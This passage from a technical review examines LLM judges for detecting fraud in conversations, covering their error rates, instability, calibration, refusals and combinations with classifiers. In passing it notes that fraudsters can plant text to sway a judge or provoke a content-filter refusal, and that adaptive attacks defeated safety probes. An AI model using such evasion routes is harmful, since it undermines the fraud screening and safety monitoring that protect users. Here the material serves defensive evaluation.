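| Nova 2 Lite | 69 | 2,300 | 2.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93 | 4,050 | 2.2% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 97 | 5,450 | 1.8% |

Claude catches about one more fraud than the ensemble and raises 3,600 more false alarms. A reviewer would have to read about 57 of Claude's flagged conversations to find one fraud, compared with 20 of the ensemble's.

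The calculation assumes that error rates on real traffic will match those on the held-out set, which nobody has tested. Every benign conversation in SEConvo is an approach from a stranger, and more than half of those labelled by people include a request for personal information. A platform where most users already know each other would probably see fewer false alarms per conversation. Real fraudsters, however, may be harder to catch than simulated ones. Even the ensemble's false-alarm rate of 18.6% is far too high for a usable detector. If 1% of conversations are fraudulent, that rate would have to fall to about 1% for half the flags to be correct.

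### Different verdicts on the same conversation

A judge can also change its verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this in LLMs that used logs of AI agents' actions to decide whether the agents had broken a written safety policy. Fraud judging is similar because the model also applies a definition to a record of what somebody did.

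They first ran the same request three times at temperature zero and counted how often two runs disagreed. Then they reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators checked for each pair of versions. The measure of interest is the excess:

excess changes = changes after rewording − changes on repetition

| Judge | Changes on repetition | Excess: sentence structure | Excess: synonyms | Excess: exceptions moved to the front |
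|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes also occur when the prompt stays the same, so without the subtraction it would wrongly look very sensitive to wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 is stable when the prompt is repeated but sensitive to where the policy lists its exceptions. GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the test, was at least as stable after rewording as on repetition.

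When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of the judges' verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. But adding irrelevant text, such as version numbers and review notes, also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Such text is probably best left out of a fraud prompt.

The ranking of the judges depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four small models under the first policy and the largest under a second one. A developer therefore has to test the fraud prompt they will actually use. Running the original prompt three times and each of three rewordings once on 200 labelled conversations produces 1,200 verdicts and costs about $3.20 with GPT-6 Sol. At least two people should confirm that the rewordings mean the same as the original.

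LLM judges can also change their verdicts when questioned. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested models by repeating or rewording the request, challenging the verdict and continuing to press the model about it, and found that all of them changed verdicts at substantial rates. A different answer to "are you sure?" is therefore weak evidence about whether the conversation is fraudulent.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small LLMs score 300 chatbot answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%. Their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters, at 0.28 and 0.34, although the raters agreed closely with each other. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average, on a 100-point scale. These are old models, and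 newer ones may track human scores better, but consistency doesn't show that any judge is accurate. A majority vote over several runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent mistake.

### Tone, style and the biases of comparison

Many of the known biases of LLM judges come from studies in which a model chooses the better of two answers. Nasrabadi lists several of them, and they matter to different degrees for a judge that reads one conversation:

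- **Position.** A preference for whichever answer comes first can't arise with only one text. The order of the examples in a few-shot prompt could have a similar effect, which a developer can check by shuffling them.
- **Self-preference.** A model may favour text that it wrote itself. This could affect a single verdict if a fraudster writes with the same model, but SEConvo can't show it, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote both the malicious and the benign conversations.
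- **Length and polish.** A preference for long or formal text can affect a single verdict directly.
- **Authority.** So can undue trust in famous institutions, which is exactly what a fake research coordinator would exploit.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing style affects LLM judges' safety verdicts on single answers. A chatbot answered 300 questions on matters such as finance and hiring. An LLM then rewrote each answer in ten ways, for example more formally, more cautiously or with the conclusion first. Six judges decided whether each version was safe.

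The share of matching verdicts was high, from 78% to 99%, but this figure can mislead if nearly all verdicts are the same. Suppose two fraud judges each flag 20 of 1,000 conversations and only two of those are the same. They agree on 964 conversations, or 96.4%, although they hardly ever agree about fraud. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

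κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Two judges that each flagged 2% of conversations at random would agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of them. An agreement rate of 96.4% therefore gives a κ of only (0.964 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.08, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. GPT-4o-mini gave matching safety verdicts on 98.9% of the rewritten answers, but its alpha was 0.13. Different judges agreed with each other even less. Their verdicts on the original English answers matched 74% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04, compared with 92% and 0.60 for questions about violence and similar harms. Alpha is hard to interpret when one label is very common, and the study had no human labels to show which judge was right. But fraud probably resembles the group with lower agreement, because the verdict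 depends more on context than on openly harmful words.

The researchers also noticed that Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at identifying what an answer contained than at detecting a missing warning. A fraud judge may have the same weakness when a conversation is suspicious because something is missing, such as a contract for a paid job.

A style test for fraud should keep every request the same and change only the wording. The developer could rewrite the workshop invitation in stiff formal English, in short casual messages and in the English of a non-native speaker. The rewrites should not add urgency or flattery, because the SEConvo prompt lists both as signs of manipulation, so a changed verdict might be correct. Dialect should be tested separately. Gabani describes an audit in which several LLMs rated identical content as less professional and more toxic in African American English than in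 standard American English. If a similar bias affects fraud verdicts, the false alarms will fall mostly on certain groups of honest users.

The opposite test changes the request but keeps the manner. If the workshop organiser asks for a card number instead of an e-mail address, with no good reason, the verdict should change to malicious. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides free software that generates both kinds of test. In its experiments, four judges had more trouble with changes in spacing and indentation than with paraphrases on two of three benchmarks. Most tests had only ten items, so one item changes the score by ten percentage points. Somebody also has to check the generated tests, because people had to correct 14 of the 16 edited agent transcripts in one set. A fraudster can also plant text in a conversation to sway the judge, so the test set should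 include examples of this.

### Confidence that carries little information

The first-pass prompt asks for a confidence between 0 and 1, which is useful only if it is lower when the judge is wrong. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier findings that stated confidence is often too high or collapses onto a few round numbers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also cites evidence from 2025 that judges are overconfident, and treats whether a correction fitted on one task works on another as a separate question. A developer should therefore not reuse a correction fitted on a different kind of judging. There is also little calibration work on fraud to draw on, since none of the 18 fraud sources in Gabani's survey reported calibration.

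Some providers also reveal the probability that the model assigned to each token it wrote, including the label. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that these probabilities rise above 0.999 when the judge replies in JSON, so they barely distinguish verdicts. On three Qwen3.5 models, the label's probability tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones. The chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one was between 0.32 and 0.49, where 0.5 would mean no information. The paper's own score, computed from the judge's written reasoning, did better, at 0.56 to 0.70 on those models and 0.66 to 0.80 on GPT-5.4-mini.

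To test calibration, a developer groups the verdicts on labelled conversations by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that was right. Suppose a judge gives 300 verdicts at 0.95, of which 252 (84%) are right, and 100 verdicts at 0.80, of which 75 are right. The expected calibration error weights each gap by the size of its group:

(300/400) × |0.84 − 0.95| + (100/400) × |0.75 − 0.80| = 0.095

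The judge is overconfident by almost ten percentage points on average.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a judge is tested on equal numbers of fraudulent and benign conversations, and 95% of its "malicious" verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 are right. The odds of fraud for those verdicts are 19 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the odds fall by a factor of 99, to 0.19 to 1, which is a probability of 16%. The judge may still report 0.95, because nothing in the transcript shows how rare fraud is on the platform. A developer has to choose the threshold using real traffic, or first adjust the confidence scores for the base rate.

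### Explanations that do not match the verdict

A judge's rationale can contradict its label. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found several cases in which the judge labelled a text safe but mentioned a safety violation when answering a different question about the same text. In one case, it labelled the Hindi translation of an answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labelled the English original safe although it lacked the same warning. Dev and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of their experiments because its written reasoning often contradicted its score. They didn't see this in Claude Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, so even closely related models can differ in whether they have this fault.

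Contradictions between an LLM judge's rationale and its label are fairly easy to find. A person, or a second LLM checked by a person, reads only the rationale and guesses the label. If the guesses often differ from the judge's labels, reviewers can't rely on the rationales.

It is harder to detect a plausible rationale that has nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. Gabani cites work in which LLMs' explanations of their decisions differed sharply from a separate analysis of which inputs had influenced them. The SEConvo prompt has the judge list the messages that support its label, which allows a simple check. A developer can delete those messages, ask for a new verdict, and compare the result with deleting the same number of other messages. If the judge cites requests for card details but calls the conversations malicious just as often without them, the citations explain little.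 The comparison only works over many conversations, because a cited message may have mattered in any one case even if the remaining messages are enough for the same verdict.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several LLMs and taking a majority vote seems an obvious remedy for the faults of one. It helps less than the number of judges suggests, because they tend to be wrong about the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If k judges have errors with an average correlation ρ, then

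effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would hardly ever happen with independent judges. At the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth 1.7 independent judges and cost three times as much as one.

The ten-judge panel in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did slightly better and was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Choosing models from different families or varying the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Neither study concerns fraud, but the SEConvo results give some reason to expect shared errors there too. Nearly all the LLMs tended to flag too much on the held-out set, and a vote among judges with the same bias would preserve it.

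A panel of judges could be more useful against unstable verdicts. Weng and colleagues found that when they reworded the policy, different models changed their verdicts on largely different items. To see what a panel would add, a developer can record which judges were wrong on each labelled conversation and calculate how strongly their errors correlate. A slightly less accurate model that is wrong about different conversations from the first judge may be a better addition than the second-best model.

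### Blocked requests

Hosted models often have a content filter that can refuse a request before the model answers. In Şenol and colleagues' second-pass test, the filter on Nova 2 Lite blocked 36% of the judgments. Nova recognised 76% of the fraudulent drifts it judged, but the final decision confirmed only 46% of the frauds that the ensemble had caught. This is close to 0.64 × 0.76 = 49%, the rate expected if the system treated a blocked request as no alarm.

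The share of refusals can be much smaller. GPT-5's service refused 6,149 (3.5%) of the scam texts that Lu and colleagues collected, for reasons such as profanity. Even that is a weakness, because a fraudster could swear on purpose to stop the judge from answering.

Developers can test for refusals by sending complete fraudulent and legitimate conversations through the same service and account that will run live, and counting the refusals separately for each class. Tests on a few mild examples may miss the problem, because the provider's filter may react to the threats and sexual content that real scams contain. If the provider offers no way to relax the filter, developers can avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own server, although the model itself may still refuse.

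### When one LLM checks another

Human labels are slow to produce, and one alternative is to have a second LLM check the first. *Scalable Threat Detection in Customer Interactions Using LLMs and LLM-as-Judge Framework* (Presto, 2026) describes such a system at Southern California Edison, an electricity company. An LLM reads customer calls and scores each from 0 to 100 for threats against staff or property, and the system converts the score into one of five levels. The LLM also writes a neutral summary and a summary focused on threats. A second LLM reads each summary and assigns its own level.

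| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Average difference in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First LLM and judge of the neutral summary | 84.3% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| First LLM and judge of the threat summary | 87.1% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Judge of the neutral and of the threat summary | 89.4% | 0.76 | 0.41 |

The paper also reports an "overall model accuracy" of 85.1%, which it defines as agreement between the first LLM and the judge of the neutral summary, without any human labels. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with human judgments. The judge receives only the first LLM's summary, so it can't detect a threat that the summary left out. The two models may also miss the same kinds of threat. If a set of calls contains 100 threats and both LLMs miss the same 50 veiled ones, they can agree on every call while missing half the threats.

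Presto describes these numbers as simulated but representative, so they don't measure how the system performed. They are also inconsistent with the paper's statement that most disagreements are between neighbouring levels. In the first row, the two sources disagree on 15.7% of calls and the average difference over all calls is 0.52 levels, so when they disagree they are on average 0.52 / 0.157 = 3.3 levels apart.

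The only human evidence is a manual review of sampled calls, with an accuracy of about 93%. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of calls or the share that contained threats, since a program that rated every call harmless would do at least as well if threats made up less than 7% of the sample. The plan to keep 200 to 500 transcripts labelled by two experts is sound, but the published results include no comparison with them. Comparing LLMs' ratings is still useful for choosing which calls a person should read, because when two LLMs disagree, at least one is wrong.

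### Checking a judge against human labels

A basic check of a fraud judge needs both of its error rates:

1. Draw a random sample of real conversations, including ones that no detector flagged. Reviewing only flagged conversations gives precision but can't reveal missed frauds.
2. Have two people label each conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, and settle their disagreements.
3. Add confirmed frauds from other records if the sample contains too few. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 has only about ten.
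4. Run the judge with the prompt, model version and handling of blocked requests that it will have in live use. Calculate its recall r on the frauds and its false-alarm rate f on the benign conversations.

These rates also allow a platform to estimate how much fraud it has. The share of conversations that the judge flags is a biased estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed frauds. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If θ is the true fraud rate, the judge flags a share r of the frauds and a share f of everything else:

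observed rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the judge flagged 180 of 200 labelled frauds and 20 of 200 labelled benign conversations, so its true-positive rate is r = 0.90 and its false-positive rate is f = 0.10. It then flags 1,400 of 10,000 new conversations, or 14%. The corrected fraud rate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%, about a third of the flagged rate.

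The corrected figure needs a confidence interval, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a method for calculating one. In this example, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0% to 10% for the true rate. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating f from only 200 benign conversations. With 2,000 of them and the same 200 frauds, the interval would shrink to roughly 3% to 7%. When fraud is rare, labelling more benign conversations therefore narrows the interval most, and these are also the easiest to find.

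The correction works only if r is greater than f (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026), and it becomes unstable when the two are close (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). On SEConvo's held-out set, r − f is 0.78 for the ensemble but 0.42 for Claude 5 Sonnet. A one-percentage-point error in the observed rate would therefore become a 1.3-point error in the corrected rate with the ensemble and a 2.4-point error with Claude.

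The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new conversations as on the labelled ones. If the judge in the example flagged only 8% of next month's conversations, the formula would give a fraud rate of −2.5%. Sampling error in f could cause this, but so could a change in the traffic or the model. The platform would need to label a fresh sample to find out which.

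## Using a classifier and an LLM together

A developer does not have to choose between a trained classifier and an LLM judge. The main ways of combining them repair different faults:

| Arrangement | What the LLM reads | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags, an LLM reviews the alarms | Flagged conversations | False alarms | Frauds the classifier missed |
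| An LLM decides where the classifier is unsure | Conversations near the threshold | Both kinds of error there | Confident mistakes |
| An LLM extracts evidence, a classifier or rule scores it | Every conversation | Reliance on the wording of one source | Signs of fraud that nobody listed |
| An LLM labels data, a small model learns from it | Stored conversations | A shortage of labels | The LLM's own systematic errors |

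Few papers describe using an LLM selectively. Among 32 papers on fraud and moderation, Gabani counted ten in which the LLM classifies directly and three in which a faster component handles routine cases and passes the rest to the LLM.

### A filter and a reviewer on SEConvo

Şenol and colleagues tested the first arrangement in the October 2026 revision. The ensemble filters complete conversations, the drift detector checks the flagged ones, and an LLM judges any drift the detector finds. The system raises an alarm only if the LLM classifies the drift as fraudulent. In the LLM-only version, the same LLM replaces the ensemble, so it processes every conversation once and most of the flagged ones twice.

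The table gives macro-F1 scores from cross-validation on the 400 human-labelled conversations. The last two columns show how many of the ensemble's alarms the complete system withdrew, calculated from the published percentages and scores.

| LLM | LLM alone, one pass | LLM alone, two passes | Ensemble, then LLM | False alarms withdrawn, of 27 | Correct alarms withdrawn, of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
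| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.872 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.862 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.797 | 0.791 | 0.852 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.806 | 0.780 | 0.842 | 7 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.842 | 4 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.747 | 0.742 | 0.837 | 11 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.799 | 0.765 | 0.832 | 7 | 24 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.820 | 0.682 | 0.725 | 16 | 74 |
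| Nova 2 Lite | 0.754 | 0.584 | 0.634 | 14 | 104 |

The filter beat the two-pass LLM with all nine judges, by 0.043 to 0.095, and every difference was significant. On the 1,000 held-out conversations, it led by 0.130 to 0.185 with the five judges tested. With only 40 training labels on the official split, the filter led with seven of the nine judges, but none of those differences was significant.

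The filter also reduces the number of calls. With Gemma, 214 of the 400 conversations reached the judge, or 0.54 calls per conversation. The LLM-only system made 1.58 calls per conversation, one for each conversation and a second for 58% of them. A thousand conversations cost $0.13 with the filter and $0.31 without it.

However, the two-pass LLM is a weak baseline, since every LLM in the table scored lower with two passes than with one. Compared with a single pass, the filtered system scores higher with seven judges and clearly lower with Claude and Nova. (Nova's content filter blocked many of its second-pass requests.) Filtering also doesn't always save money. Claude cost $20 per thousand conversations behind the filter but $6.49 when it judged every conversation in a first pass, because the second-pass prompt sets no length limit and Claude wrote long explanations.

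### Why the reviewer added no accuracy

The ensemble alone had a macro-F1 of 0.874, and no judge improved on that. On the held-out conversations, the ensemble alone scored 0.888 and the filtered systems scored 0.853 to 0.885.

The ensemble's errors explain this. Of the 400 conversations, it correctly flagged 192 as fraud, wrongly flagged 27 benign ones, and missed 23 frauds. An LLM reviewing these alarms can only withdraw them, so it cannot recover the missed frauds. Because correct alarms outnumber false ones by about seven to one (192/27), the LLM raises accuracy only if it withdraws false alarms at more than about seven times the rate at which it withdraws correct ones. Claude withdrew 59% of the false alarms and 39% of the correct ones, a ratio of only 1.5. Gemma did little harm mainly because it confirmed nearly every alarm.

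The 23 frauds that the classifier missed never reached the LLM judge. When the same LLMs made the first pass, they recognised between 48% and 78% of these frauds, so the combined setup excluded the conversations where an LLM could have helped most.

The drift detector made almost no difference to the final result. It found a drift in 214 of the 219 flagged conversations, and removing it changed macro-F1 by at most 0.008.

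An LLM reviewer might be more useful on a real platform, where most alarms are false. In the earlier example with 10,000 conversations and 100 frauds, the ensemble would catch 96 frauds and raise 1,850 false alarms. If gpt-oss-120b withdrew alarms at the rates in the table, about 83 frauds and 1,100 false alarms would remain. The share of alarms that are frauds would rise from 5% to 7%, but the system would lose 13 frauds that the ensemble had caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a human review and of a missed fraud. The estimate is rough because it is based on how the model treated just 27 false alarms.

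### First stages that flag generously

The SEConvo ensemble was trained to give final verdicts. A classifier can flag more conversations if a second model reviews them, because a false alarm then only leads to another model call. AI companies use this approach to look for dangerous requests in chats with their own models.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version of the system in which a small LLM read everything and a larger one read the roughly 10% that the small one flagged. Both models were trained for this task rather than only prompted to do it. The small model cost about a third as much to run as the large one, so the two stages together cost about 43% as much as running the large model on everything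 (0.33 + 0.10). The small model accounted for 77% of that total.

That made the first stage the obvious place to save money. The researchers replaced it with a linear probe, a small classifier that applies logistic regression to a model's activations, the internal numbers the network computes as it processes text.

The probe reuses activations that Claude already computes when it answers, so it adds almost no computation. The new system needed about an eighth of the computation of the previous version, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total overhead of about 1% when the system is used with Claude Opus 4.0.

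According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final score combines the probe's score, weighted 55%, with that of the larger second-stage classifier, weighted 45%. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the two helps because they pick up partly different signals. The finished system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. If the 5.5% and 0.05% figures describe the same traffic, the second stage clears about 99% of what the probe flags, whereas most of the alarms on SEConvo were correct.

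Attackers tested the system for more than 1,700 hours, and Anthropic reports one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the system resists deliberate attacks, but it doesn't measure the share of dangerous requests the system misses in ordinary use.

OpenAI also uses the sequence mentioned at the start, a fast classifier followed by a slower reasoning model, for GPT-5's thinking models. *Exstill* (2026), a processor-design paper that also surveys how AI companies screen traffic, reports that the reasoning model decides whether the user may see the answer. The security company NeuralTrust describes an additional detector for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, which reads activations. If it finds a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to continue.

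A marketplace or dating site can use the same two stages, but it has no activations to reuse for the probe, because no language model generates the conversation when two people write to each other. The platform would have to run a model over each transcript first, which makes the probe more like the embedding-based SVM that scored 0.851 on SEConvo's held-out conversations. A company whose own chatbot talks to the possible fraudster could apply a probe directly to the chatbot's activations.

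### When a trained filter goes out of date

A filter that passes on many conversations must still recognise new scams well enough to include them. Ma, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting Continuously Evolving Scam Calls under Limited Annotation*, using real calls from a Chinese recruitment platform. In one period, scammers sold worthless training courses for software testing jobs. Later they told much the same story about live-stream selling.

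A BERT-type classifier had an F1 of 0.927 on calls from the period it was trained on, but 0.006 on later calls, where it caught about 0.5% of the scams. An LLM that reviewed only the calls this classifier flagged would have received almost none of the later scams.

Ma and colleagues instead used a small prompted LLM as the filter. For each of five scam types, they asked it whether the call contained anything related to a deliberately vague description, such as "offering many job positions". The filter passed on 24% of the real calls, including 92% of the scams. When a single question covered all five types, it passed on 8% of the calls but only 67% of the scams.

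A large LLM then compared each remaining call with a list of scam signs and a list of normal signs, such as a specific work address or an invitation to an interview. This time the filter improved accuracy as well as cost. F1 was 0.466, compared with 0.325 when the large LLM read every call. Ma and colleagues suggest that removing the easy calls lets the model concentrate on relevant ones. Another likely reason is that the large LLM can't mistakenly flag normal calls that the filter has already removed.

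The list of normal signs also helped, since F1 fell to 0.384 without it. SEConvo's second-pass prompt has no such list, and its judges often mistook legitimate requests for fraud. One would be easy to add, but a scammer can fake normal signs, for example by inventing an office address. Even with the list, the full system had a precision of only about 0.35.

### Sending only the doubtful conversations

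An LLM that decides the doubtful cases could correct both false alarms and missed frauds, whereas one that only reviews alarms can't recover missed frauds. On SEConvo, accuracy would rise from 0.875 to between 0.930 and 0.953, depending on the LLM, if it were possible to always choose whichever of the ensemble and the LLM was right.

This ceiling is less promising than it looks, because it assumes we always know when to prefer the LLM, which is the difficult part. Even with a coin toss in place of the LLM, a perfect choice between the two would have an accuracy of 0.875 + 0.125/2 = 0.938, since the coin would be right on half of the ensemble's mistakes.

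Şenol and colleagues tried a rule that sends a conversation to the LLM whenever the ensemble's three members disagree, which happened in 14% of cases. Under cross-validation, macro-F1 changed by between −0.017 and +0.005, and none of the changes was significant. On the held-out conversations, macro-F1 fell by 0.013 to 0.023, and the drop was significant for three of the five LLMs.

The rule's effect on accuracy follows from a short formula:

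change in accuracy = share sent × (LLM's accuracy on those cases − ensemble's accuracy on them)

The rule sends the doubtful 14% of cases to the LLM, so an LLM that is ten percentage points more accurate on them raises overall accuracy by only 1.4 points, and a less accurate one lowers it. The rule also can't correct a mistake that all three members make.

The rule raised macro-F1 for every LLM only on the official split, where the ensemble had 40 labels. The gains there ranged from 0.024 to 0.043, and none was significant (smallest adjusted p = 0.120). They are still plausible, because an ensemble with so few labels is easier to improve on.

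Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Scam Shield*, had more success with a similar rule on single messages. Four classifiers read each message, and if they disagreed, the message went to a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on 20,000 examples. Accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the fine-tuned model alone and 0.86 for the best classifier. The average time per message on a laptop was 0.83 seconds, compared with 1.91 for the fine-tuned model alone, which implies that about 43% of messages reached the LLM. Fine-tuning probably made the difference, because the same LLM had an accuracy of only 0.59 before it, even with examples in the prompt.

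A numerical score allows finer control than a vote. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe such a system at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the request passes.
- If it is at or above τ₂, the system treats the request as an attack.
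- If it lies between them, a prompted LLM decides.

One version had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. In another, 8% of the requests went to Flash and the combination did better than either part alone, but the error bars were wide. Unlike most of the SEConvo judges, Flash was about as accurate as the classifier that ran before it, so it was more likely to improve decisions on the doubtful cases. The work also contributed to the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. However, probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, and adaptive attacks still often succeeded.

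The two thresholds should lie on either side of the score at which the classifier's verdict changes, which need not be 0.5. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that flags scores above 0.15. A margin of 0.05 sends scores from 0.10 to 0.20 to the larger model, while a margin of 0.15 sends every score from 0 to 0.30. That may be most of the traffic, in which case the larger model accounts for most of the running time.

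### Checking what the filter cleared

Şenol and colleagues think the LLM would be better used on some of the conversations that the ensemble has cleared, selected by a calibrated rule. They have not tested this, but their held-out results show why some selection is necessary.

The ensemble cleared 425 of the 1,000 held-out conversations, including 18 frauds. Gemma flagged 13 of those 18, but it also flagged 204 benign conversations in the whole set. The ensemble had wrongly flagged 93 benign conversations, so it must have correctly cleared at least 111 of the 204. Running Gemma on every conversation the ensemble cleared would therefore catch 13 more frauds and add at least 111 false alarms.

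A cheaper option is to send the LLM a sample, have people check what it flags, and add the confirmed frauds to the classifier's training data. A purely random sample will seldom include any given fraud. On the platform with 10,000 conversations and 100 frauds, the ensemble would clear about 8,050 conversations, only four of them fraudulent, so a random sample of 500 of those would usually contain no frauds.

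Random sampling is more useful for discovering that the filter has stopped working than for finding individual frauds. If a new kind of scam made the filter miss nearly every fraud, the same sample would contain about five frauds. To find individual frauds, the developer should sample more heavily just below the classifier's threshold. The developer should also send a few randomly chosen conversations straight to human reviewers, because the LLM may miss the same frauds as the classifier.

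### Extracting evidence

An LLM can also identify what a conversation contains and leave the verdict to a simpler method. *Targeting the Needle, Ignoring the Haystack* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM-assisted classifier for scam calls. The classifier detects which cues from a fixed list, based on expert knowledge, appear in a transcript, then combines them by logical rules into a verdict.

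In the co-author offer to the soil chemist, for example, the cues might be "offers paid work", "asks the worker to pay" and "gives a contract that can be checked". A rule could flag any conversation with the first two and without the third. It would treat a story about soil research and one about live-stream selling the same way, because neither topic is a cue. A reviewer can see which cues led to the flag, and a developer can change the rule without retraining anything.

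Wu and colleagues report that the method is more robust and efficient than traditional classifiers, particularly when the type of service changes. Ma and colleagues' trained classifiers failed in that situation, and the two studies share some authors. The method's main weakness is its list of cues, because a new trick may involve none of them. Errors in finding the cues also affect the verdict.

A developer with few labels could replace the fixed rules with a logistic regression that learns a weight for each cue. Forty labelled conversations are far too few to learn weights for thousands of word counts, but might be enough for ten yes-or-no answers. Şenol and colleagues did not try this on SEConvo. If an LLM supplies the answers, it still has to read every conversation, so this method reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of LLM calls.

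SE-OmniGuard, the system in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, divides the reading in a similar way, but an LLM also gives the verdict. The small LLMs, called "worker agents", are copies of Llama 3 8B that each answer a different question. GPT-4o-mini, the "control agent", assigns the questions and gives the verdict based on the workers' reports. None of the models was trained for the task.

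Dividing the work this way helps most with attacks that build trust without yet obtaining anything, because a worker that looks only for manipulation tactics doesn't need an open request for information. The researchers expect the small workers to save money compared with using a large model throughout, but their main results cover only accuracy and F1. Each conversation requires several LLM calls, so the system would almost certainly be slower and more expensive than a single small classifier.

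### Training a small model on an LLM's labels

If the LLM only labels stored conversations to train the small model, judging a live conversation takes only as long and costs only as much as running the small model. The small model learns the LLM's consistent errors, though it may average out the random ones.

*Personalized Attacks* offers some evidence that LLM labels can be good. Two people and GPT-4o-mini rated the success of 900 simulated attacks on a three-point scale, and their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.796). This figure includes the agreement between the two people, so if they agreed perfectly with each other, the LLM's agreement with them could be as low as about 0.69. The raters also knew that every conversation was malicious, so the result is only weak evidence of how well an LLM can separate fraud from honest outreach.

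Using an LLM to label training data is much riskier when fraud is rare. In the example with 10,000 conversations, Claude 5 Sonnet flagged 97 frauds and 5,450 benign conversations. If those verdicts became training labels, about 98% of the "malicious" examples would be wrong, and the small model would learn to flag ordinary requests. People would have to check those labels, or at least a large sample of them, before training.

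Anthropic avoids labelling rare cases by training its classifiers on synthetic conversations, which are generated from its developers' written rules about what is allowed and what isn't. A fraud team could generate equal numbers of honest and fraudulent offers the same way from its written definition of fraud, including honest offers that ask for a passport number. The test conversations should still come from real users.

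Gabani describes a livestreaming service that trained a lightweight content-moderation classifier on the outputs of a large model that handles both text and video. In a controlled test on the live service, the system reduced views of unwanted streams by 6% to 8%.
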